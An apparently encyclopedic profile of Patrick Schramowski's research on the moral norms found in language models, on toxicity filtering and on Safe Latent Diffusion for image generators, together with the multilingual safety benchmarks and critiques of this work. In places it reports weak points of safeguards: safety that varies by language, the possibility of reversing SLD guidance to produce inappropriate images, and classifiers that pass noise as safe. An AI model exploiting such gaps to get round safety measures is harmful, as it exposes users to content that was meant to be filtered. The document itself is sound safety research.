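# Patrick Schramowski on openness, safety and value alignment in generative AI

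## Who Patrick Schramowski is and where his views are found

Patrick Schramowski is a computer scientist from Dortmund who studies why language models and image generators produce offensive, biased or violent material, and what their developers can do about it. He leads a research group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and has a doctorate from the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). He is the first author of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a 2022 method for steering an image generator away from unwanted content. He also worked with fifteen co-authors on LAION-5B, an open dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web.

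His work rests on three connected positions. He holds that models absorb human norms from the text and pictures they learn from, including a rough sense of what people approve of and condemn. He also holds that developers can use these norms to steer what a model produces. And he wants datasets and safety tools to be open to study by people outside the companies that build the models. The second position depends on the first, because a developer can tell a model to avoid what people find wrong only if the model has some representation of it. Outsiders can check whether it does, and whose idea of wrong it has, only if they have access to the data and the model.

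### Career and affiliations

Schramowski worked at start-ups while studying computer science in Dortmund from 2011 to 2017. He was chief technology officer of MateApps, then chief executive of Leanamics and co-founder of Pflegix, according to the timeline on his TU Darmstadt page. In 2017 he joined the university's machine learning group under Kristian Kersting, who supervised his doctorate and has co-authored most of his papers. He was already working at DFKI when he defended his thesis in March 2023.

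Schramowski gives his current position as research group leader. DFKI lists him in its Darmstadt unit, Foundations of Systems AI, with the German science doctorate Dr. rer. nat. A 2026 DFKI conference notice also places him in CERTAIN, its centre for trusted AI, but DFKI does not call him a professor in either listing.

He also belongs to hessian.AI, the AI centre of the German state of Hesse, and has ties to Lab1141, which TU Darmstadt runs jointly with Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops language models. Björn Deiseroth, one of his co-authors on SLD, has been affiliated with both the company and the university. LAION is a looser organisation, which the Japan Times (2023) described as a small team of volunteers around Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher from Hamburg, building the world's biggest free set of AI training data. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Schramowski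 and his colleagues set out to make safer, was trained on that data.

### The harms he studies

He worries mostly about harms an ordinary user might run into, such as insults and slurs, stereotypes about women or ethnic groups, and unrequested pictures with nudity or violence. For text, he uses the term "toxic degeneration" to describe a language model sliding into abusive language as it writes. *Tactful machines* (2022), a TU Darmstadt press release about his research, gives the example that a search engine should not respond to "elderly people" by suggesting "steal from".

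He has also written briefly about larger dangers. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Supervised Learning of Machine Ethics*, Schramowski (2023) warns that letting machines into areas such as the military "could be devastating for world peace and security". He also mentions that people work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, partly because they fear a superintelligent system might pursue goals that conflict with ours. He doesn't estimate the probability of that outcome, and his experiments deal with everyday harms.

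### How norms get into a model

Training data is the material a model learns from. For these models it is mostly text and pictures from the web, in amounts nobody could read through. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, learned from some 8 million web pages. Nobody labels this material. The model predicts a missing word in a piece of text, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) according to how wrong the prediction was. Schramowski gives the example "It is criminal behavior to", where "steal" is a probable next word. A model that predicts well here has learned a link between stealing and crime, although nobody set out to teach it ethics. It learns the web's slurs and stereotypes in the same way.

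The model turns each word, sentence or picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and training puts things with similar meanings close together. Researchers often measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

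Schramowski and his co-authors used this to measure gender bias. They computed how close the embedding of a question such as "Was the plumber here today?" was to those of "Yes, she was" and "Yes, he was". Then they subtracted the "he" figure from the "she" figure and averaged the results over four similar questions. Receptionist scored 0.817 and nurse 0.724, while plumber scored −0.575 and president −0.576. The scores reflect how people write about these jobs. In much of his later research, he looks for a similar pattern for "do" and "don't", which he calls the moral direction, a line in the embedding space along which phrases are ordered from forbidden to approved.

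Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written prompts, use these embeddings. A diffusion model, the kind discussed here, starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt's embedding, until a picture is left. Many of these systems get that embedding from an existing model that they leave unchanged, either a language model or CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Schramowski concludes that his findings about embeddings are directly relevant to image generators.

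"Weights" is roughly another word for parameters. When a developer releases a model's weights (open weights), anyone can run, inspect and alter the model. Releasing the training data is a separate decision. OpenAI released neither for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Schramowski calls this "especially unfortunate", given how much concern the toxic output of such models had already raised.

### Before, during and after generation

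Developers can try to keep a model from producing violent pictures by filtering its training data, which means removing unwanted material before training begins. Some have used CLIP to remove pictures of weapons and similar content. Schramowski objects that a model trained without examples of cruelty cannot distinguish it from anything else. He also argues that filters make mistakes, citing an audit of C4, a very large collection of web text, which found that filtering had removed texts from and about minorities.

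A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and intervene while it generates output, which is called inference-time safety. SLD does this by intervening in the steps that turn noise into a picture in a diffusion model. Another example is using the moral direction to guide a language model as it generates text. Alternatively, the developer can add a post-hoc filter, a classifier that checks the finished output and withholds it if it looks unsafe.

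The phrase "post-hoc safety tools" fits Schramowski's approach only loosely. SLD is post hoc in that it comes after training, but he and his co-authors present it as an alternative to filtering finished pictures, because it changes the picture while the model is still making it. Some of his other work applies at other stages. Q16, which he developed with Christopher Tauchmann and Kersting, flags offensive pictures in a dataset so that the dataset's makers can document them. He has also worked with Manuel Brack on further training of a finished model, in which a person picks fitting explanations from those the model produces and the model then learns from the chosen ones.

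These methods require different degrees of openness. Filtering requires the training data, and SLD requires access to the generator as it runs, but a post-hoc filter needs only the output. Schramowski told TU Darmstadt, about steering text with the moral direction, "We don't need access to the parameters of the model". This is compatible with his complaint about GPT-3, despite a slight tension between them. A separate model can be used to evaluate text that a closed model proposes, but outsiders need the data and the weights to find the source of the closed model's bad behavior.

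### Whose views the papers express

It takes some care to separate Schramowski's views from those of his co-authors, because he hardly ever publishes alone. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists 34 journal and conference entries under his name up to 2025, all with co-authors. He is first author of five. Two of these concern moral choices in language models, one shows how to correct a plant-science model using its own explanations, and the others are the papers on Q16 and SLD. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work and the last is usually a senior researcher. Schramowski has not been first author of any listed entry since SLD, but he is last author of LlavaGuard (2025), an open system that judges whether images are safe.

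Schramowski's thesis is the only long text in his name alone. He notes that its chapters may repeat his joint papers word for word, so its sentences are not always his own. It ends with an account of who did what. The Moral Choice Machine, an early system for extracting dos and don'ts from text, came from Sophie Jentzsch's master's thesis, and he developed the algorithm with her. He introduced the moral direction himself, and Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen did much of the survey work with human participants.

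His part in LAION-5B was narrower. He ran Q16 over the dataset, analysed what it flagged, and helped write the passages on ethical and social questions. Six other people led the project, so there is little basis for reading the whole case for the dataset's release as his.

Schramowski has said less in his own words about openness than about safety or value alignment. His mission statement covers the ethical implications of AI, the hidden knowledge in large models and "human-centric" systems, but doesn't mention open data or open weights. In his thesis, he makes the complaint about GPT-3 and argues that people must be able to see which factors a system relies on, such as race or gender in a credit decision, before they can tell whether it is misaligned. Readers have to infer the rest of his position from the code he and his colleagues put online and from his work on LAION-5B.

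Press quotes need a different kind of caution. In 2022 Schramowski told TU Darmstadt that the moral views in a language model "largely coincide with those of the study participants". The claim in the next sentence, that a language model contains a moral world view, is the press office's. Schramowski is much more guarded in the thesis, where he describes models as mathematical constructs that mirror their data. He writes that they offer no view on what is actually right or wrong, and that people should not use them for advice. He adds that he does not aim to show that a machine can "understand" morality.

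He also writes that "humans should stay in control", after a passage on how norms differ between societies and change over time. In his view, whether a system counts as aligned depends on which users one asks, and he doubts that a single model can represent the differing opinions of several cultures, at least with the methods of 2023. That led him to ask whether all ethical information should be stored in a model's parameters. He suggested an external store of knowledge that users could add to and correct, in discussion with groups such as legal and ethical councils.

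GRACE, a more recent system from a paper he co-wrote with Felix Jahn, Yannic Muskalla, Lisa Dargasz and Kevin Baum, goes some way in that direction. It separates moral judgment from practical decisions. As DFKI describes it, a "moral module" uses logic-based rules to determine what an AI agent may do in a given situation, and learns those rules from the feedback of an instructor, typically a human. A "decision module" then picks the best practical step within those limits, and a "guardian" monitors compliance. The paper uses an AI therapy assistant as its example. GRACE gets its norms from an instructor whom others can question and correct, whereas the moral direction gets them from the many unknown people who wrote the training data.

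## Human moral norms inside language models

The earliest evidence for Schramowski's claim that models absorb human norms comes from the Moral Choice Machine of 2019. It takes a question such as "Should I kill people?" and checks whether its embedding lies closer to that of "Yes, I should" or "No, I should not". With u for the question, a for the yes and b for the no, the score is

score = cos(a, u) − cos(b, u)

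and a positive result counts as a "do". The system averages the score over several wordings, such as "Is it okay to ...?" It put lying among the don'ts and preferred toasting a slice of bread to toasting a hamster, according to TU Darmstadt's *Artificial Intelligence develops moral compass from human texts* (2019), a press release.

The team also trained versions on news and books from 1510 to 2009, on the Bible and on the constitutions of different countries. The scores changed with the period and the source, according to TU Darmstadt's project page *The Moral Choice Machine*. One would expect this if the norms come from the training text and not just the wording of the questions.

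### The moral direction

The 2019 method needs a matching pair of answers for every question. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues replaced the answers with a single line through the embedding space. They used BERT, a Google language model trained on English books and Wikipedia, in a version that produces one embedding per sentence.

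The team began with 64 verbs, among them smile, thank, murder, slander, eat and travel. Most came from the dos and don'ts that the Moral Choice Machine had found, and the team added some neutral ones. They put each verb into ten question templates and averaged the ten embeddings to get one point per verb. Then they ran a principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the line along which points are most spread out. The questions differ only in their verb, so this line should reflect whatever separates the verbs most. It ran from murder and brutalise at one end to congratulate and welcome at the other.

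The vector of length 1 along that line is m, the moral direction. Any new phrase with embedding u gets the score

score(u, m) = u · m

which is its position along the line. (To compute it, multiply the matching coordinates of u and m and add up the results.) Finally, the team divided every score by the size of the score for "kill people", the most extreme phrase, so that the scores fall between −1 and 1.

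"Kill" scores −0.9, while "kill time" scores 0.4. Adding "time" makes the score positive because the embedding represents the whole question, not just its verb. A list of banned words would treat both phrases the same way.

To compare these scores with human opinion, the team asked 29 students in Darmstadt 117 yes-or-no questions. Twenty-three used a verb alone, 82 used a verb with some context, and the other 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little without context. A second study put the same questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the answers of 234 people from ten countries. A question scored 1 if everyone answered yes and −1 if everyone answered no. The model's scores correlated with the students' at r = 0.78 and with the online group's at r = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

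| Phrase | Model | Darmstadt students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

These are strong correlations for a model that nobody had trained on ethics. But the list runs from killing people to smiling and includes many easy cases, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be on a list of disputed questions. The model is far from both groups on meat, and it is nearly neutral about helping old people, which almost everyone approves of.

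The direction m accounts for 25.64% of the variance among the verbs. Schramowski and colleagues call this about-a-quarter share "the majority of variance", but concede that it may look low. It is about twice the 12.11% they got with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the older model behind the Moral Choice Machine. The second and third components had almost no correlation with human scores (0.03 and −0.01), so any moral information this analysis recovers is mostly in the first.

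The correlations with human scores depend heavily on the choice of verbs. They fell to 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01 when the team drew three random sets from the 1,000 most common English verbs, but a new set of clear dos and don'ts gave almost the same scores as the original (r = 0.92). It seems that the embeddings do contain the information, but that finding it reliably takes some prior idea of which verbs carry moral weight.

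In a test on longer statements, the direction picked the more acceptable of two in 84.16% of 966 pairs, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. Besides BERT, the team tested GPT-3, which it could query but not look inside. After seeing two example questions, GPT-3 matched the human judgments 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for guessing.

### Using the direction to filter text

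The team then used BERT's moral direction to control a different model, GPT-2. GPT-2 writes one word or piece of a word at a time, picking each from a shortlist of likely continuations. Before GPT-2 picks, BERT scores the text so far with each candidate added, and a filter removes candidates that bring the score below a threshold t. The filter always keeps at least five candidates so that GPT-2 can still finish its sentence.

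The test set was RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings. GPT-2 completed each opening ten times, and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, rated the results. For openings that were already toxic, GPT-2 had an 87% chance of producing at least one toxic completion. The filter cut this to 29% at its strictest setting (t = 0.5). For harmless openings, the chance fell from 47% to 6%.

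Some of that drop came from a change the team made to how GPT-2 draws up its shortlist. With the new settings and no filter, the figures were already 71% and 29%. The filter still did better than PPLM, the strongest rival method in the comparison, at 49% and 17%. But Perspective API detects rude or disrespectful comments and has biases of its own, as the team points out. So GPT-2 became much less abusive, which is a narrower result than following human norms. Safe Latent Diffusion later applied the same idea to images.

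### Do norms found in text have any authority?

The journal paper by Schramowski and colleagues has the same disclaimers as his later thesis, so the phrase "moral world view" in TU Darmstadt's press release goes further than the paper does. The researchers had used similar language when they titled an early version *BERT has a Moral Compass*, but they settled on "human-like biases" for the journal. That description is better because the experiments show that a model's scores line up with many people's yes-or-no answers, while a world view would also need reasons and some way to settle conflicts between norms.

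A deeper objection is that being common in text does not make a norm right. In the Moral Choice Machine's results, models trained on old books and on recent news sometimes give conflicting answers. Both answers can't be right, and counting words in either source won't show which one is.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticize Delphi, a model that other researchers trained to make moral judgments about everyday situations. Its makers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it only reports what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgment is by nature a statement about how people ought to act, so a machine that issues such judgments creates and reinforces norms whatever its makers intend.

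Schramowski is easier to defend than Delphi's makers as long as he is only measuring, because nobody has to obey a correlation. This defence is weaker for the GPT-2 experiment, where the score and a threshold somebody chose determine which sentences readers see. The norms in BERT's training data then have an authority that no one gave them, even if few people would object to removing the insults.

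Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. They see ethics as something people work out through debate and dissent, which an average of existing opinions can't replace. The Darmstadt students' score of 0.0 for eating meat is a good example. About half said yes and half said no, but a score of 0 from the model marks a phrase as neutral, so comparing the two scores treats disagreement as indifference.

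Their third complaint is that Delphi's data mixes moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi rates drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", which is health advice. Schramowski's templates have a similar problem, since "Is it polite to ...?", "Is it recommended to ...?" and "Is it allowed to ...?" all go into one average. The verbs that define the direction also include relax, cuddle and enjoy, which are more pleasant than morally good, so m may partly measure whether a phrase sounds nice.

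### Other languages, other norms

Schramowski and colleagues warned that BERT, which learned from English text, may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of this century. Schramowski then helped to test whether the finding holds in other languages. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) translated the verbs and templates into Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese. They compared XLM-R, a multilingual model, with a separate model for each language.

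They first took a plain average of XLM-R's word embeddings and found the moral signal mostly absent, with correlations to the human answers between −0.30 and 0.10. They then trained the model further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, after which the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages. This supports the original claim, but reading out the norms usually requires a model tuned to represent whole sentences.

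It doesn't show that each language carries its own speakers' norms. The human answers came from the original studies, whose online participants lived in ten countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, but no Chinese-, Czech- or Arabic-speaking ones. So Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models' scores with survey results from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. The scores differed between languages, but none matched the average human pattern, and the differences between languages did not follow those between cultures.

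Film subtitles suggested that an apparent difference in values between languages can come from the model misreading a sentence. XLM-R gave "Pure poison" a score of −0.69 and its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", a score of 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". "I'll strangle you!" scored −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. These are the worst cases, because the team chose the sentence pairs with the largest gaps. Negation also caused problems, and the researchers had to reword parts of the questionnaire to get coherent scores.

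Two outside studies also found that models' moral judgments depend on the language of the question. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that models' choices sometimes departed sharply from human preferences. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) concluded that models adapt to each language and do not impose English norms on all of them. This conclusion is more hopeful than that of Hämmerl and colleagues. Differences between languages are welcome only if they match what the speakers think, and those that Hämmerl and colleagues found did not.

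Developers usually give chat models further training to refuse harmful requests, but how safely a model answers can still vary between languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024), which Schramowski co-wrote, tested this with M-ALERT, a set of 15,000 risky prompts in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish). A second model judged whether each answer was safe. None of the ten models studied closely gave safe answers at least 99% of the time in all five languages. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, gave safe answers to every English prompt about tax crime but to only 67.7% of the same prompts in Italian.

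Models sometimes answered less safely in English than in other languages. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55% of the English prompts about propaganda and to 96.5% of the German ones. Much of this variation does not show up in overall averages. QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, gave safe answers 97% to 98.3% of the time in each language, but its answers to the same prompt got the same verdict in all five languages only 89% of the time. The models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Friedrich and colleagues blame the variation on gaps in the safety training data for particular languages.

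Some of the variation may be legitimate. The models did well on hate speech almost everywhere but badly on cannabis and propaganda, and cannabis is legal in some countries. Excluding those two categories raised the overall scores by around 2%. M-ALERT therefore lets users choose which categories to count, so a country or company can apply its own policy.

### Letting people correct the values

Because no single set of norms may suit everyone, *Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), which Schramowski also co-authored, proposed a way for users to change a model's norms without retraining it. The system stores written corrections outside the model. For each question, it finds the correction with the most similar embedding and, if the match is close enough, places it before the question. In one example, the model's answer is that aircraft do not pollute the environment.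 Adding the sentence "Aircrafts pollute the environment" before the question reverses the answer.

The team tested this on moral questions with T0, an openly available language model. T0 alone gave the expected verdict 63% of the time. Adding a store of 398,468 entries raised this to 86%, and a selection of 29,825 did equally well. The team then added about 3,000 entries for questions where the system had found no close match, and accuracy reached 91%.

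No real users took part in the experiment. The corrections and the test questions both came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which Delphi's makers had used for training. The 91% therefore measures agreement with that collection's annotators. Talat and colleagues had criticised the data behind the collection because the known annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. The experiment shows that a store of corrections can shift a model towards a given set of values, which is what a user from another culture would need, but it does not show that this works for such a user.

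This only partly answers the objection about authority. It moves the choice of norms from unknown web authors to identifiable people, who can explain themselves and change their minds. But it also lets people with bad intentions influence the norms, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. They think users should not be able to overwrite certain values, which again raises the question of who chooses those values.

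Schramowski's more recent work looks for many separate concepts inside a model instead of one line from bad to good. It uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that turn a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable idea, a property called monosemanticity. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), which he co-wrote, introduced a score for this property and a training method that uses labelled examples to tie a chosen concept to a known place among the features. When that concept is toxicity, whoever labels the examples decides what counts as toxic. In tests on toxicity, writing style and private attributes, the method improved detection and allowed finer steering with less damage to the text. Because the score also requires labelled concepts, *Measuring Monosemanticity in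 Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a measure that works without them.

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025), which Schramowski also co-authored, adds human-written rules on top of such features. The system first finds the features that signal a concept such as terrorism. It then treats the concept as true or false for a given text and applies rules such as "terrorism implies unsafe". It can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept while the model writes. On five-step logic puzzles, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50.3% to 95.3%, though the researchers had given the system each puzzle's rules and its logic engine did the deduction.

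For safety, the team tested only whether the system could recognise unsafe text, using BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 kinds of harm. The plain autoencoder, judged by its most active feature for each kind of harm, had a balanced accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the feature whose activity differed most between text with and without that harm raised this to 73.4%, and combining features in small decision trees raised it to 83.0%. A small decision tree is far easier to inspect and dispute than a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and its author can be asked to justify it.

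The gains were uneven. Detection of terrorism rose from 52.2% to 86.0%, but detection of misinformation about ethics, law and safety reached only 62.0%, and detection of non-violent unethical behaviour 64.8%. The system was therefore weakest on the categories closest to ordinary ethics. Helff and colleagues think the autoencoder has no features that correspond well to these ideas. This does not contradict the finding of a moral direction, which came from a different model and method.

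## Steering image generators away from harmful content

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers an image generator away from a written list of things to avoid, using the generator's own response to that list. It does roughly for images what the BERT filter did for GPT-2's sentences, but without a second model to do the scoring. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) bases the method on classifier-free guidance, which Stable Diffusion already used to follow prompts.

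### From ordinary guidance to safety guidance

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of numbers called a latent. At each step the model estimates how much of each number is noise, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. The model makes the estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two is what the prompt contributes, and classifier-free guidance exaggerates it:

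guided estimate = u + g(p − u)

Here u is the estimate without the prompt, p is the estimate with it, and g is the guidance scale. A larger g makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. One model can produce both estimates because its developers left out the captions for some training pictures. The technique is called classifier-free because it needs no separate classifier to check whether the picture fits the prompt.

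SLD adds a third estimate, h, which the model makes from the list of unwanted concepts. The default list has 20 entries, including hate, nudity, blood, drug use, weapons and cruelty, and Schramowski and colleagues modelled it on content policies such as the one for OpenAI's DALL-E. The formula becomes

guided estimate = u + g(p − u − γ), with γ = μ(h − u)

The difference h − u is the push that the unwanted concepts would give. The factor μ sets how much of that push to subtract, separately for each number in the latent:

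μ = min(1, s × |p − h|) where p − h < λ, and 0 elsewhere

The threshold λ decides where SLD acts. Schramowski and colleagues treat the places where p − h falls below it as those where the prompt is leading towards the unwanted content. The safety scale s determines how quickly μ rises to its cap of 1, which is there to prevent visible flaws in the picture. (Their printed equation has "max" instead of "min", but their text describes a cap.)

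Suppose that for one number in the latent, u is 0.10, p is 0.30, h is 0.32 and g is 7.5, with a threshold of 0.01 and s at 1,000. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. SLD applies its correction because p − h is −0.02, which is below the threshold. The product s × |p − h| is 20, which the cap reduces to 1, so γ is 0.22 and the result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05. Guidance now lowers the number slightly from 0.10 instead of raising it to 1.60. If h had been 0.20, p − h would have been 0.10, which is above the threshold, and SLD would have left the result at 1.60.

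Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up of up to 20 of the roughly 50 steps, SLD makes no correction, so the prompt alone determines the basic composition. Momentum adds a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens the correction wherever SLD keeps steering in the same direction. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, which helps when unwanted content already fills much of the picture by the time SLD starts to act.

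Schramowski and colleagues offer four presets because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits. The weak preset usually removes splashes of blood but may leave a nude in an oil painting. When the original image showed a naked person, the medium preset tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

### The 2022 results

To test SLD, the team built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The team searched Lexica, a website that collects generated pictures and their prompts, for 26 terms, such as "bullying" and "drug use", and took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each. Lexica matches search terms to the pictures themselves, so a prompt could qualify without containing any offensive words. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter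 for bad language would have let almost all of them through.

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version current in 2022, generated ten pictures for each prompt. Two classifiers then checked them, Q16 for offensive content in general and NudeNet for exposed genitals. A picture counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The last column of the table gives the FID, which measures how much a large set of generated pictures differs from real photographs (lower is better).

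| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s | Threshold λ | Inappropriate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SLD | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

A negative prompt, the simplest alternative, brought the rate down to 18%, about as effective as medium SLD. It replaces u with h in the ordinary guidance formula, which steers the whole picture away from the list, not just the parts where the threshold allows it. This changes the picture more than medium SLD does, and it takes up the negative prompt, which users want for their own purposes.

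Some prompts still often produced inappropriate pictures with SLD, which the averages don't show. Without SLD, the worst prompt in a sample of 25 would be expected to give inappropriate pictures 96% of the time. Strong SLD lowered this figure only to 72%, and maximum SLD to 60%.

In a separate test for ethnic bias, the team generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "Japanese body" and "Nigerian body". More than 75% of the Japanese pictures showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The training data had the same slant. About 90% of the 100 training pictures closest to "japanese body" were explicit, compared with an average of 22%. With strong SLD, the rate fell to 12% for Japan and 9.25% overall.

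Schramowski and colleagues say that SLD has "no adverse effect on overall image quality", although the FID worsened with each increase in strength. They argue that FID does not always match what people prefer, and cite a study in which online workers compared pictures made with and without SLD. The workers rated the SLD picture as equal or better in quality in about 63% of cases, and as equal or better at matching the prompt in about 60%. These figures include ties, and workers still preferred the original in more than a third of comparisons. The researchers report that workers tended to prefer the SLD pictures at stronger settings, and suggest that cheerful additions such as happy pets were the reason. If so, SLD was changing harmless pictures in ways the prompts had not requested.

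Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that FID and CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, can miss a wrong colour or the wrong number of objects. They list SLD among the methods whose makers relied on such measures, but note that it also had a human study. The losses in utility they measured were in methods that retrain the text encoder, which turns the prompt into an embedding. SLD does not change the encoder, so it may not have the same problem.

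### Eleven models and 1.5 million pictures

The first paper tested only Stable Diffusion. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, including Schramowski, ran the I2P prompts through 11 models and produced more than 1.5 million pictures. Instead of SLD, they used negative prompts and Semantic Guidance (SEGA), a related method from the same group that also steers away from a written description. They tuned both to change pictures about as much as strong SLD does.

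All 11 models produced inappropriate pictures, at rates from 31% to 55%. One prompt containing the word "happy" still led to disturbing faces. SEGA cut the rates to between 4% and 27%, while negative prompts cut them to between 6% and 40%. Paella, a model with a different design, had the highest rates, 55% without SEGA and 27% with it, and MultiFusion had the lowest, 31% and 4%. MultiFusion has the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a more capable text encoder, and Brack and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering works better when the model represents the meaning of the instructions well.

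Brack and colleagues also compared steering with data filtering. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 had removed explicit pictures from its training data, yet 23% of the pictures it generated from sexual prompts were still inappropriate, compared with 29% for the unfiltered version 1.4. SEGA reduced version 1.4's rate to 5% without filtering. They take this as support for leaving some unsafe material in the training data. Version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

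### Objections and the authors' answers

Both papers depend on classifiers that make many mistakes. Schramowski and colleagues concede that Q16 often flags harmless pictures, and they estimate that its false-alarm rate is roughly equal to the 9% still flagged under maximum SLD. If so, most of that 9% were false alarms, and SLD works better than the table suggests. Brack and colleagues add that these classifiers were not designed for AI-generated pictures, and that prompts from Stable Diffusion users may not represent what other people ask for.

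In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that Q16 and NudeNet also frequently pass meaningless noise as safe, so a defence can improve its score by ruining the picture. They instead use a vision-language model to sort images into four categories, one of which is for pictures that no longer relate to the prompt.

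The older scoring method is still in use. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark of image safety classifiers, cites many papers that rely on Q16. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers a newer type of image generator, scored I2P pictures with the same two classifiers but counted more kinds of nudity. Similar scores in different papers may therefore share the same errors or measure slightly different things.

The word list raises the question of whose norms SLD enforces. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what is inappropriate, that I2P covers only certain concepts, and that the model's representation of these concepts may reflect the groups who dominate its training data. They respond that anyone running SLD can edit the list. This gives people more control than the moral direction did, since they choose the topics themselves. But the training data still determines how the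 model represents "obscene gestures", and Q16, the judge, also reflects particular norms because it was trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated as moral or immoral.

Using one list for everything is also a technical weakness. Kil and colleagues argue that SLD combines many harms in a single embedding. As a result, they say, a weak correction misses some harms, while a strong one damages harmless parts of the picture. They split "sexual content" into smaller groups such as nudity and sexual acts, locate each in the picture, and steer only that region towards a safe substitute, such as a clothed person. Their description of SLD as "indiscriminate" is slightly overstated, because the threshold restricts where SLD acts. However, the threshold of 1 used at the maximum setting restricts very little.

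SLD uses the same list to define what to avoid, detect whether it is appearing, set the direction of the correction and determine how long it lasts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that this works when harmful content is easy to separate from harmless content, but becomes unreliable when the two overlap. The paper's add-on checks at each step how far the correction would also affect harmless content, and weakens or withdraws it accordingly.

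Some bias remained even with strong SLD, as the countries whose images had the most nudity before still tended to have the most afterwards (a correlation of 0.52). Schramowski and colleagues accept that SLD alone does not solve the problem, that somebody has to identify a bias before SLD can counter it, and that the datasets themselves need work. Combining SLD with filtered training data worked best in the "body" test, where nudity fell from 36% in version 1.4 to 9% with SLD, 12% in the filtered version 2.0, and 6% with both. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), which Schramowski co-wrote, calls SLD and similar methods "reactive" because they take the training data as given.

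Finally, a censor could use SLD as easily as a parent could, because it suppresses whatever is on its list. Schramowski and colleagues raise this danger, and also point out that someone could reverse the guidance to produce mainly inappropriate pictures. They urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly what it suppresses. The list is ordinary text, so publishing it would be easy and would let users dispute individual entries. But the method doesn't require operators to publish it, and users who see only the finished picture may not notice that anything is missing.

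### SLD against newer defences

Researchers still use SLD as a baseline, and it performs fairly well on ordinary prompts for a method from 2022. The table shows the share of unsafe images in three comparisons, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Comparison | Test | No defence | SLD | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice and colleagues | I2P | 48.9% | 13.5% (strong) | 12.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | I2P, sexual prompts | 32.1% | 8.2% (maximum) | 7.3% |
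| *Decoupled Safety Control* | CoPro, seven kinds of harm | 22.3% | 17.0% | 13.1% (SLD with the add-on) |

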